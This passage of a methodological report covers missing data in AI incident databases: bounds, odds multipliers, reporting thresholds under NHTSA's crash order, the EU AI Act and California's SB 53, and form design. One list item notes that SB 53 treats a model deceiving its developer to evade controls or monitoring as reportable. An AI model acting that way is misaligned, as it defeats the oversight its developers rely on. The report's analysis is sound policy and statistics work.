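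A table of multipliers gives 0.1 and 1 equal weight, even if the analyst thinks one is far more likely. *Probabilistic bias analysis* gives the multiplier a probability distribution. The analyst draws a value at random from this distribution, calculates the adjusted share, and repeats this thousands of times. *Quantitative bias analysis in practice* lists among the method's advantages that it produces a familiar estimate with an interval, and that the interval can include random error as well as bias.

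The main objection is that the answer then depends on the distribution the analyst chose. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* calls the method "semi-Bayesian" because the analyst specifies prior distributions but has no formal model for updating them with the data. The table shows the results for the 2022 crashes under three distributions that all put the multiplier mostly or entirely between 1/8 and 2.

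| Distribution of $\lambda$ | Middle estimate of the share | 95% interval | Probability that the share is below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal, with 95% of values between 1/8 and 2 | 7.3% | 4.0–17.9% | 15% |
| Every value from 1/8 to 2 equally likely | 11.7% | 4.4–17.7% | 6% |
| Every *ratio* from 1/8 to 2 equally likely | 7.3% | 4.1–17.1% | 23% |

The intervals are similar, but the probability of being below the regulator's threshold varies almost fourfold. "Equally likely" is not a neutral choice either. In the second row, more than half of the probability is on multipliers above 1, while in the third row three-quarters of it is below 1. (These intervals cover only uncertainty about the blanks, because the question is about these 392 crashes and not a larger population.)

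Defenders of the method can reply that complete-case analysis also assumes a multiplier, of exactly 1. Readers can at least criticize a distribution that is stated. Lash, Fox and colleagues, in *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis*, argue that writing down the sources of error and giving them values counteracts people's tendency to be overconfident in research results. Analysts can also try several distributions that give extreme values more or less weight, as *Sensitivity analysis for contamination in egocentric-network randomized trials with interference* does.

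The reply is convincing as long as the analyst publishes the alternatives. Otherwise a single probability such as 15% looks as if it came from the data. An analyst who can't justify a whole distribution can state part of one. For example, someone who is 90% sure that the blanks are no more severe than the completed records can be 90% sure that the share is no higher than 11.2%, without saying how likely the lower values are.

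### Comparing developers or years

When a comparison involves two groups that are both missing severity values, the worst-case range for the difference between them is wider than the range for either group alone. Suppose developers A and B each have 200 incidents, and 40 of each developer's records have no severity rating.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20 | 50 |
| Not severe | 140 | 110 |
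| Blank | 40 | 40 |
| Share severe, complete cases | 12.5% | 31.25% |
| Worst-case range | 10–30% | 25–45% |

B's share could be from 5 percentage points lower than A's to 35 points higher, so the bounds alone don't show which developer has the larger share. But for A's share to exceed B's, more than 30 of A's 40 blanks would have to be severe, even if none of B's were. Only an eighth of A's completed records are severe, so this would require very unusual record-keeping.

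The result also depends on whether the multiplier is the same for both developers. If both have the same multiplier, between 1/4 and 4, B's share is 16 to 21 points higher than A's. If their multipliers can differ within that range, the gap is 10 to 27 points. Analysts should normally let the multiplier differ between developers, because companies differ in how they learn about injuries. They should also let it differ between years if the reporting rules have changed.

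Higgins and colleagues tested the combined results of 17 trials of haloperidol, a drug for schizophrenia, in this way. Across the trials, patients on the drug were 1.57 times as likely to improve as those on a placebo. Two of the trials lacked results for 41% and 50% of their patients.

| Assumption about missing patients | Ratio of improvement rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the analysis | 1.57 | 1.28–1.92 |
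| Odds of improvement halved in both groups | 1.70 | 1.37–2.12 |
| Odds of improvement doubled in both groups | 1.42 | 1.19–1.69 |
| Best case for the drug | 2.42 | 1.95–3.00 |
| Worst case for the drug | 0.94 | 0.79–1.12 |

The evidence of a benefit disappeared only in the worst case, which assumed that every missing patient on the drug failed to improve and every missing patient on the placebo improved. Higgins and colleagues also used the trials' reasons for missing results. They counted patients who left because the drug wasn't working as not improved, and assumed that those lost for administrative reasons did as well as the rest of their group. This gave a ratio of 1.79. Incident databases that distinguish "withheld" from "not yet known" would allow a similar analysis.

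Rubinstein and colleagues show how assumptions accumulate, using a hypothetical study with about 21% of its outcomes missing. In the study, a treatment appears to raise the risk of an outcome by 13.5 percentage points, but the true increase is about 17 points.

| Assumption | Range for the increase in risk |
|---|---|
| None | −7 to 35 points |
| People with informative blanks are at no less risk than the rest | 0 to 33 points |
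| The same, and at most 80% of blanks are informative | 3 to 29 points |
| Instead, their risk is between a third and three times that of the rest | 4 to 29 points |

In the same example, informative blanks could explain away the apparent effect only if they raised the risk at least sevenfold and nearly all of them were in the untreated group.

When two groups are compared, the tipping point for one can depend on what the analyst assumes about missing cases in the other, which is easy to overlook. In a simulated registry, Eriksson found that a treatment's apparent benefit disappeared if missing patients in the treated group scored 7.2 points worse than predicted. The calculation assumed a shortfall one third as large among missing patients in the control group, a ratio that Eriksson calls illustrative. Assuming equal shortfalls in both groups would have given a different tipping point.

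### Scales with several levels

If severity has more than two levels, the analyst can calculate bounds for the share of incidents at or above each level. CarExpert's breakdown of the 98 crashes with a recorded severity gives these results:

| Severity | Crashes known to be at least this severe | Share of complete cases | Worst-case range for all 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury or worse | 52 | 53% | 13–88% |
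| Moderate injury or worse | 33 | 34% | 8–83% |
| Serious injury or worse | 11 | 11% | 3–78% |
| Fatal | 6 | 6% | 2–77% |

Unlike averaging numerical ratings, this approach doesn't require anyone to decide how many minor injuries are as bad as a death. If the reports missing a severity rating are no more severe than the completed reports at any level, each complete-case share becomes the upper limit for its row.

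Even when a record's severity field is blank, its other details may still rule out some levels. If, according to the narrative, an ambulance took the injured driver to hospital, the crash was at least "minor". The analyst can then use the lowest level still possible for the lower bound and the highest for the upper bound. This keeps more information than treating the severity as completely unknown or guessing a single level.

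### Total losses and the unrecorded catastrophe

Unlike a share, which can't exceed 100%, a financial loss has no upper limit. Manski notes that if outcomes have no upper limit and some values are missing, we can't infer anything about the average from the recorded data alone. If losses can't be negative, the total is at least the sum of the known losses, but we can't set a maximum.

Suppose a database lists 100 frauds that used AI. We know the losses for 90 of them, which total \$9 million. If we assume the other ten each had the average loss, the total for all 100 is \$10 million. But if one of those ten cost \$200 million, the true total would be at least \$209 million, and we couldn't detect the error from the other 99 records.

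Fitting a distribution to the known losses may not help. Financial losses are often *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few very large ones make up much of the total. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds $x$ is

$$P(\text{loss} > x) = \left(\frac{c}{x}\right)^{\alpha} \quad \text{for } x \ge c,$$

where $c$ is the smallest possible loss. If $\alpha$ is 1.1, half of all losses are below $1.9c$, but the average is $11c$. If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the average is infinite. An estimate of 1.1 from 90 known losses would have a 95% interval of about 0.87 to 1.33, so the data couldn't even show whether the model has a finite average.

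One better way to deal with the ten blanks is to find an upper limit on each missing loss. If bank records show that none of those ten victims had more than \$2 million to lose, the total can't be more than \$29 million. The analyst can also report a quantity that one extreme value can't dominate, such as the median. With ten of the 100 losses missing, the median must lie between the 40th and 51st smallest of the 90 known losses, however large the missing ones are. The number of frauds that cost over \$1 million is also bounded, because the blanks can add at most ten to the known count.

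Sometimes it is best not to give an estimate. Mengesha and colleagues recommend abstaining if experts can't agree on a range or if the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom. In their chatbot study, they also treated the harms recorded in a database as a minimum and excluded any random draws below it. The same rule makes sense for losses if duplicates and false claims are removed first.

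### Blanks in both severity and cause

To find the share of incidents in which AI caused severe harm, the analyst needs two fields, and either may be blank. The table shows 100 imaginary incidents.

| | AI caused the harm | AI did not cause it | Cause blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| **Not severe** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Severity blank** | 8 | 7 | 15 |

Ten incidents certainly qualify. Another 38 might: the 15 severe ones with an unknown cause, the 8 that AI caused with unknown severity, and the 15 with both fields blank. The share is therefore between 10% and 48%. Complete-case analysis would use only 35 of the 100 incidents and give 10/35, or 29%. It would discard 27 incidents that have a blank field but certainly don't qualify, such as the 7 that AI didn't cause.

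Combining the fields record by record gives a much narrower range than combining two published summaries. In the summaries, 30% to 60% of the incidents were severe, and AI was responsible for 30% to 80%. Someone who had only these two ranges could conclude only that between 0% and 60% of the incidents were both severe and caused by AI. Limits calculated this way are called Fréchet bounds.

The odds multiplier also works here. If incidents missing one field resemble the complete records with the same value in the other field, and the 15 incidents missing both fields resemble the 35 complete ones, the estimate is 28%. Halving the odds in all three groups lowers it to 22%. Treating the groups as independent may be a mistake, because a company that withholds the severity of its worst incidents may withhold the cause for the same reason.

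The summary of the 2022 crashes doesn't establish that driver assistance caused any of the 11 serious or fatal ones. At least 2.8% of the crashes were serious or fatal, but the share in which driver assistance caused a serious injury or death could be anywhere from 0% to 77.8%.

### How to report the results

Eriksson proposes a minimum set of results for registries with missing data, including the complete-case and adjusted estimates side by side and at least one tipping point. A similar procedure for AI incidents has six steps:

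1. Define the quantity, and give the number of records, known severe incidents and blanks. Separate the blanks by reason if the database allows it.
2. Compare the blank and completed records on the fields that both contain, such as the developer, date and source.
3. Report the complete-case result beside one that uses weighting or multiple imputation.
4. Give the worst-case bounds, then add assumptions one at a time and show the range after each.
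5. Find the tipping point for the decision at hand, and explain why the blanks could or couldn't reach it. In a comparison, let the multiplier differ between the groups.
6. If the results include probabilities, show them for more than one distribution. If the plausible range is too wide to be useful, give the minimum and don't offer a single estimate.

The published summary of the 2022 crashes doesn't contain enough detail for the second step or for the adjusted estimate in the third. A short statement of the other results could read:

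Companies gave the injury severity for 98 of 392 crashes, and 11 of those 98 (11%) were serious or fatal. The serious or fatal share of all 392 could be anywhere from 3% to 78%. If the other 294 crashes were no more severe than the 98, the share is between 3% and 11%. It is below 5% only if at most 8 of the 294 were serious or fatal, which is possible because many of them may be known only from automatic air bag alerts. These figures cover only reported crashes and don't show whether driver assistance caused them.

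## What current reporting forms ask, and how severity decides what is reported

How much an analyst has to estimate depends partly on the incident reporting form. Some have no field for severity, cause or version. Others make those fields optional, or require an answer but accept "unknown". Some laws require a report only if the harm was serious enough or of a particular kind, so whether any record exists can depend on the company's own judgement.

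### Severity, cause and version on the forms

The table compares the AI Incident Database (AIID), NHTSA's crash form and a proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Some AIID annotators use CSET's harm taxonomy. Sidhu and colleagues list the components that CSET's researchers want in a mandatory reporting system. The crash form entries come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

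| | AIID | CSET proposal | NHTSA crash form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | No field | Nature and severity of the harm | Highest injury severity alleged |
| Cause | No separate field | No separate component, but technical data and context could help | Whether the automation was engaged, how the vehicle was moving before the crash, and the narrative |
| Version | No separate field | Would come under technical data | "Automation feature version" |

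Companies must complete every field on the crash form or give a reason why they can't, such as not having the information by the deadline. The instructions for the original 2021 version, NHTSA's *Incident Report Form*, told companies to mark such values as "unknown" with a menu option or checkbox. A company that fails to answer fully or truthfully risks a penalty of up to \$27,874 per violation per day, but an honest "unknown" is a valid answer. Injury severity could therefore be unknown for 294 of 392 driver-assistance crashes even though no field was optional.

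The version field may have become less informative. The 2025 order mentions only one field, which it describes as "the name, such as a trade name or other designator", instead of separate fields for the system, hardware and software versions. If a company can answer with a trade name such as "Autopilot", even an unredacted entry may not identify the software.

The European Commission has produced two incident reporting forms. One is for providers of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Olarte Moure's *How to report serious AI incidents* (2025) describes five sections in this form, beginning with administrative information and data about the system. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025) lets a provider file an initial report, a follow-up and a final report, or combine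 the first and last, so a provider can report an incident before its investigation is complete.

The high-risk form has separate entries for when the provider detected the incident and when it became aware that the incident was reportable. If a provider detected a fault on 1 March and decided on 20 March that it had to report it, the form would show the 19-day gap. An analyst could use these dates to see how long providers take to judge severity and cause, though only for incidents they eventually reported.

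The Commission's other form is for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* gives the form's publication date as 4 November 2025. Providers can use the form to show that they are meeting a separate duty to report serious incidents and the measures they take in response.

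### An audit of 12 reporting systems

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI incidents or flaws, including systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. A flaw is a weakness or unwanted behaviour that may not have harmed anyone yet. For each system, the researchers counted the fields and checked which of 29 kinds of information they covered, such as severity, location and steps to reproduce the problem. The table shows six of the 12 systems.

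| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information covered, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's form for security flaws | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| AIID | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | 21 |
| MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |

The OECD published its framework of 29 criteria as a common standard for countries and institutions. It covers more kinds of information than any of the other 11 systems, but a report can meet the standard with 22 of the 29 fields blank. The framework was not open for public submissions when Longpre and colleagues examined it, although some countries, including the Netherlands, were using it to share information internally.

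Optional fields can bias the data even if every answer is accurate. People are probably more willing to fill in 22 extra fields about a death than about a minor error, so severe incidents would tend to have fuller records. AIAAIC is less exposed to this bias because nine of its ten fields are required, but it also collects less information. The volunteers who submit incidents to AIAAIC and AIID have no legal duty to update their reports.

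Most of the 12 systems collect only the model's name or leave other details to a free-text field. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the location and how the person reached the model, such as through the developer's website or another company's product.

Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. This could affect which severity levels are missing from the data, because an employee who knows about serious harm may have the most to lose by giving their name. Nine systems offer a way to make reports public, and eight share or coordinate reports with other organisations. Because not all of them do, someone reporting a flaw in several companies' models may have to fill in several forms that use different categories.

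An early version of Longpre and colleagues' own form had no "unknown" option, so people who couldn't identify the AI system had to choose one anyway. A wrong guess is worse than a blank because an analyst can't tell from the record that the person was guessing. Security researchers asked for an "unknown" option but warned against making it too tempting.

### Laws that require reports only above a threshold

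The EU's AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents". European Commission (2025) draft guidance repeats the Act's definition, under which an AI system must have led to the harm "directly or indirectly". Four kinds of harm count:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
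- serious harm to property or the environment.

California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, and requires them to report "critical safety incidents". As Sidhu and colleagues explain, these also fall into four groups:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
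- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would not meet the first definition if nobody was hurt. Deception can be reportable without injury, but the developer has to judge whether it "materially" increased the risk of a catastrophe.

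New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition. Under an earlier version, an incident qualified only if it caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least \$1 billion in damage.

| Law | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
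| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU start date is less clear. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the reporting rule for high-risk systems and gives a start date of 2 August 2026. But National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems.

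According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its start date may not have moved. However, the delayed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty may have little practical effect until those rules apply. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as machinery that already have their own safety laws. The duty for general-purpose models is also outside chapter III.

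The same incident can meet one of these thresholds and fall below another. California officials said that a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, fell below the state's threshold, but OpenAI notified the EU about it. A count of only the incidents that California requires companies to report would not include it.

### How a threshold distorts the data

Suppose two companies each have 1,000 incidents with the same mix of severities, rated from 1 to 5. Both must report "serious" incidents, but company A takes this to mean level 3 or higher, and company B takes it to mean level 4 or higher.

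| Severity | Incidents at each company | Reported by A | Reported by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 860 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **140** | **40** |
| **Share at level 5** | **1%** | **7%** | **25%** |

Companies A and B have identical incidents, but B files fewer than a third as many reports. B therefore looks safer if we compare the number of reports, but more dangerous if we compare the share that are severe, because 25% of its reports describe the worst kind of harm, compared with 7% of A's. This can happen even when every field in every report is complete and accurate.

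When a company reports only the incidents it considers serious, a regulator that receives 40 reports doesn't know whether the company left out 100 incidents or 10,000, so worst-case bounds can't correct for the omissions. The regulator also can't use the reports to estimate what share of all incidents were serious.

A threshold can also hide a change in the number of incidents. If new safeguards reduced every level 4 incident at company B to level 3, its reports would fall from 40 to 10. If its level 3 incidents then doubled, it would still file 10 reports. The fall would correctly reflect less severe harm, but the regulator would not see the doubling.

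The EU definition depends on cause as well as severity, so the company has to judge whether its system led to the harm. If it is unsure, it may decide not to report. For example, a bank that can't tell whether its credit model treated applicants unlawfully might never submit a report. The reports could therefore contain few incidents with an unknown cause.

NHTSA's crash order relies less on companies' judgement. Whether a serious crash is reportable depends on facts such as an air bag deployment, and the company doesn't have to decide whether the automation caused the crash. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that it chose a broad and objective definition of "crash" to limit subjective decisions by companies.

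Companies must still use some judgement in reporting minor crashes of vehicles with automated driving. Since June 2025, a company has had to report such a crash if it reasonably expects more than \$1,000 of property damage. Otherwise, it must report the crash only if no other vehicle was involved or the automated vehicle struck something. NHTSA wanted to leave out many cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated vehicle. The change mostly removes crashes in which the automated vehicle was probably not at fault, so the share of reported crashes in which it struck something will rise even if the vehicles drive exactly as before.

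Severity also affects how much a company knows when it first reports. Under the crash order, a company that learned on 1 May of a crash that put someone in hospital would have to report it by 6 May, but would have until 15 June if the crash caused only property damage. The EU similarly gives companies 2 days to report a major infrastructure failure and 15 days to report most other serious incidents. First reports of the most urgent incidents may therefore have the most blanks, especially for cause.

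### The 2025 changes to the crash order

NHTSA's third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. The agency said it wanted to reduce paperwork while keeping the information it needs to find safety defects. The table gives the reasons in NHTSA's supporting statement and the 2026 notice, and the likely effects on the data.

| Change | NHTSA's reason | Likely effect on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer fields | The removed fields were not critical to safety | Less detail for researchers |
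| Updates only when a company receives new information | Scheduled updates added work even when nothing had changed | No regular prompt to look for missing details |
| No monthly report if there is nothing to report | Less unnecessary work | Silence becomes harder to interpret |
| Usually one company reports each crash | Duplicate reports had little value and sometimes caused confusion | Fewer double counts, but fewer second accounts |
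| Five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one | One-day reports required staff at weekends, and NHTSA often took several days to follow up | More time to find out who was hurt |

NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319 under the previous rules. The extra four days for serious crashes could make first reports more complete. NHTSA also says companies usually contact it directly after particularly noteworthy crashes.

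Missing reports are harder to recognise now that companies with no new crashes or updates no longer have to file a monthly "nothing to report" form, sometimes called a nil return. A company that files nothing in May may have had no reportable crashes, may not have heard about one, or may have failed to report one. A nil return could not reveal crashes that a company didn't know about, but it did distinguish a company that had checked its records from one that had forgotten to file.

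The rules on updates leave many fields blank. NHTSA expects companies to update about 9% of their five-day reports on Level 2 driver assistance, or 333 of 3,704 a year. If three-quarters of these reports initially lacked the injury severity, as in the 2022 data, 66% would still lack it even if every update filled in a missing severity. For automated driving, NHTSA expects updates to only 4% of five-day reports, partly because those vehicles usually record more detail from the start.

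The duty to update applies only to crashes that met the five-day criteria. If a company reported a crash as minor property damage and later learned that someone went to hospital, the crash would appear to need a five-day report. But if the person only saw a family doctor, the company would not have to add the injury.

When companies submit an update, they must complete the whole form again, and NHTSA publishes it with a new version number. Analysts can compare versions to see which unknown severities companies later filled in and whether those crashes turned out to be severe. But the crashes with updates are not a random sample, because someone had to bring the company new information.

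### Consumer Reports' objections

Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, supported keeping the crash order but criticised the amendment. It argued in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that NHTSA should have dealt with companies' failure to report crashes before reducing the requirements. It particularly objected that the car needing a tow was no longer enough to require companies to report a Level 2 crash.

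This change affects severity figures as well as the number of reports. Suppose companies would have reported 1,000 Level 2 crashes in a year under the old rules, 50 of them serious or fatal, and that 300 of the 1,000 were reportable only because of towing. Under the new rules they would report 700, including the same 50. The share that were serious or fatal would rise from 5% to 7.1%, although the roads were no more dangerous.

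In comments to NHTSA the following year, Consumer Reports (2026) also objected that companies can still ask the agency to withhold three fields, including the version and the narrative. It accepted that some technical details may be trade secrets but argued that accounts of crashes on public roads should rarely be confidential. NHTSA replied that federal law bars it from releasing confidential business information and that it had already limited confidentiality claims to these three fields.

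Consumer Reports' most serious objection concerns "notice", the rule that companies have to report only the crashes they hear about. The organisation cited a federal investigation into two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the process to transmit crash information. It learned of a death in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of a crash in Philadelphia a month later when federal investigators contacted it.

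NHTSA kept its definition, noting that notice can come from any source, including news reports, complaints and lawsuits. This doesn't answer the objection, because a company may still not learn of a crash from any of these sources, especially if the crash is mild.

NHTSA also rejected suggestions to require total mileage from each company or independent checks of the reports. It said that it could request mileage during an investigation, and that checks would delay early warnings. The agency plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which may give the public another chance to propose changes.

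## Designing forms and follow-up so that blanks cause less bias

NHTSA's crash form requires an answer in every field but accepts "unknown", so companies still leave gaps. A better design can reduce the resulting bias by making blanks depend less on how bad the harm was and more on facts in the record, which moves the data from missing not at random (MNAR) towards missing at random (MAR). It can also record why a field is blank, which gives the analyst a clue to the missing value.

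### Recording the reason for a blank

An empty severity field could mean that nobody was hurt, that nobody has checked, or that the company won't say. Five codes would separate the main possibilities.

| Code | Meaning | Example | What an analyst can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Someone checked and found none | Doctors examined the passengers and found no injuries | Treat the field as complete |
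| Not yet known | The answer may still emerge | Investigators haven't finished examining a crashed bus | Check again later |
| Cannot be known | No surviving evidence could settle the question | A company deleted the chatbot logs | Calculate bounds |
| Withheld | Someone knows but won't publish it | Tesla's software versions | Request or demand it |
| Not applicable | The question doesn't fit the incident | The failed component in a deepfake scam | Exclude the incident from that calculation |

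Suppose that 10 of 100 incidents are known to be severe, 30 are known not to be, and 60 have a blank severity field. The share of severe incidents is then between 10% and 70%. If the codes show that 35 of the blanks mean "no harm", the range narrows to 10% to 35%.

The codes don't make the data MAR, because a company may still withhold the severity of its worst incidents. But they let the analyst make a different assumption about each kind of blank. Suppose 15 of the remaining 25 blanks are "not yet known" and 10 are "withheld". The analyst might assume that the odds of severity are 0.5 to 1 times those in the completed records for the "not yet known" incidents, and 1 to 4 times for the "withheld" ones. The overall share of severe incidents would then be between 12% and 16%.

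Survey evidence supports recording refusals separately from "don't know" answers. *Patterns of item nonresponse behaviour to survey questionnaires are systematic* examined 360,628 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study that offered both "I don't know" and "Prefer not to answer". About 67% of participants chose the first at least once, and 8.8% chose the second. On an average question, 2.2% chose the first and 0.16% chose the second. If the study had offered a single "no answer" option, researchers could not have distinguished the few refusals from the many "don't know" answers.

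The paper suggests some people may choose "I don't know" to avoid admitting they would rather not answer. A company could likewise enter "not yet known" for something it prefers to hide. The form could discourage this with fields for whom the company has contacted and when it will check again.

Some blanks need a clearer question instead of a code. *Are You a Boy or a Girl?* describes answering as a series of steps, beginning with understanding the question and then retrieving the information. A reporter who doesn't know whether "serious injury" includes a broken wrist can't complete the first step, so a definition beside the field would help.

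### Accepting approximate answers

Sidhu and colleagues propose a template in which reporters mark dates, economic damage and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. This extends the "known" and "potential" labels that some annotators already use for causes.

A form that accepts only exact figures can create informative blanks. Officials usually count deaths exactly, while a company may know only that a privacy breach affected between 200 and 500 people. If the company can't enter a range, it has to leave the field blank or invent a number. With a range, the analyst can use 200 for the lower bound and 500 for the upper one.

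Approximate information can end up being treated as missing. In *Vigi4Eudra-score*, Christ, Dubrall and colleagues (2026) studied reports of suspected side effects in EudraVigilance, the European drug-safety database. The data they extracted gave the dates of treatment and reaction only as a full day, month and year. If a doctor knew only the month, the researchers had to treat the time between taking the drug and the reaction as missing.

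Reporters should also say how confident they are in each range, preferably as a number, because the database's staff can't test a phrase like "fairly confident" against the results. If reporters are 90% sure of each range, about nine in ten ranges should contain the final figure, which staff can check once investigations finish.

### Capturing versions and times automatically

A person who has to type the model version may not know it, or may look it up only if the incident is serious or the model is notorious. If software writes the version into every conversation's record, nobody has to decide whether to look it up. Any remaining blanks will mostly depend on the product used, which is already in the record.

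The template by Sidhu and colleagues fills in the submission time automatically and leaves the version for the reporter to enter. But their guidelines for companies recommend logging version identifiers and settings while a system runs, and keeping a dated history of changes to the model, its safety filters and its access to tools.

An incident form can then connect to those logs. Longpre and colleagues included an optional session identifier in their form so that developers could find the right records, and several developers asked for an automatically generated link. A "report this conversation" button could supply that link, along with the version and the product, so the user wouldn't need to know any of them.

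Automatic capture still has gaps. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that developers can't easily observe incidents involving open-weight models, which other people can download and run. They recommend reporting requirements for the whole chain of companies that deploy a model. Detailed logs also raise privacy concerns, because they can identify users even after a company has removed their names. Saving only the version, settings and time would be much less risky than saving the conversation, but less useful for finding the cause.

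### A quick notice and a scheduled update

A company can usually identify the system and describe the event before it knows the full harm. Sidhu and colleagues therefore propose limiting the first report to basic facts, an approximate scale and suspected causes. A shared ID would link this report to the follow-up and final reports. The form by Longpre and colleagues requires only 6 of up to 30 fields, and it shows some of the others only if earlier answers make them relevant.

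The method of requesting updates matters as much as the number received. Suppose 100 of 1,000 incidents are severe, and first reports give the severity of 50 of the severe incidents and 450 of the others. The table compares two ways of filling in the remaining 500.

| Follow-up rule | Severe, completed | Others, completed | Observed share severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 50 | 450 | 10% |
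| Update when news arrives, which resolves 80% of severe blanks and 10% of others | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Ask about every blank after 90 days, which resolves 20% of both | 60 | 540 | 10% |

Updating incident records only when news arrives makes the data worse than never updating them, because news is more likely to arrive about severe incidents. Asking companies about every incident on a fixed schedule gives about as many complete records without that bias, but only if they make a similar effort to investigate each one. The form should therefore ask what they did to find out.

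The database should also keep each version of a report with its date, so that analysts can compare incidents at the same age.

### Recording who judged the severity

A severity rating from a doctor who examined the patient is better evidence than one from a language model that read a news article. A form should therefore record who or what rated the severity, when, and from what evidence. These fields make the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption more believable, and they let an analyst estimate separate error rates for doctors, company staff and language models.

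Some types of reporters may leave more fields blank than others. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) compared drug-safety databases, excluding reports that mention Covid-19 vaccines.

| | US database (FAERS) | Japanese database (JADER) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from physicians | 25.0% | 70.5% |
| Reports from consumers | 53.4% | 7.4% |
| Patient's age recorded | 60.4% | 90.8% |
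| Patient's sex recorded | 53.8% | 95.7% |
| Patient's weight recorded | 21.6% | 37.2% |

The Japanese reports are more complete, perhaps because physicians wrote most of them, although the two countries' reporting rules also differ. Weight is optional, and Panajotovikj and Mestres suggest that people may record it mainly when it seems medically relevant. If so, patients with a recorded weight are not typical. Optional severity fields could have the same problem.

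A single severity rating may also be too crude. Some harms look minor for each person but affect many people, so Longpre and colleagues now ask separately about severity for individuals and for society.

### Protecting people who report honestly

McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies rarely share candid accounts of AI harm because people suing them may obtain their internal records through legal discovery. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Lawsuits over severe harm are likely to be more expensive, so companies have the strongest reason to leave out the severity or cause of their worst incidents, which makes the data missing not at random (MNAR).

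McGregor wants AI to have a blameless reporting culture like aviation's. In the meantime, he advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer, but it wouldn't give outsiders any data.

A law could instead bar the use of incident reports as evidence of fault, while leaving logs and witnesses available to the court. Injured people could still sue, and companies would risk less by being candid. The law would also need to penalise concealment, or silence might still be the safest choice. Matias and Zhang say New York's RAISE Act already gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

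Employees may need to report anonymously, but then nobody can ask them for missing details. Longpre and colleagues made contact information optional and explained to reporters how it helps with follow-up. A numbered mailbox would also let anonymous reporters read questions and reply.

### Whether to force an answer

Critics argue that mandatory fields produce guesses and discourage people from reporting at all. *Internet trials* gives some support to this view. Most participants accepted compulsory questions if they could opt out or write their own answer. If no option fitted, they imagined that they might pick a false answer or quit. They were predicting their own behaviour, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

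Offering "don't know" may also have a drawback. *Political and affective polarisation in a democracy in crisis* describes a Spanish political survey that let people skip questions but didn't offer "don't know", because its designers thought the option would attract people who wanted to save effort. *The dynamics of political and affective polarisation* describes a later survey of five countries, in which people who skipped a question saw a reminder and had to confirm their choice. That survey offered "don't know" only for questions that required specific knowledge. The review *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* reports mixed evidence on whether the option harms data quality.

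Whether people are asked in writing or by telephone also affects how many answers are missing. *A randomized trial of mailed questionnaires versus telephone interviews* found that between 0.7% and 6% of answers to each question were missing by mail, compared with at most 0.5% by telephone. By mail, people skipped about 1% of stand-alone questions but 3–6% of those that came later in a block. They also chose "don't know" more often by mail than by telephone (13.9% versus 2.7% for the statement "I am as healthy as anybody I know"). However, "don't know" was the middle option, so some people may have used it to mean "neutral".

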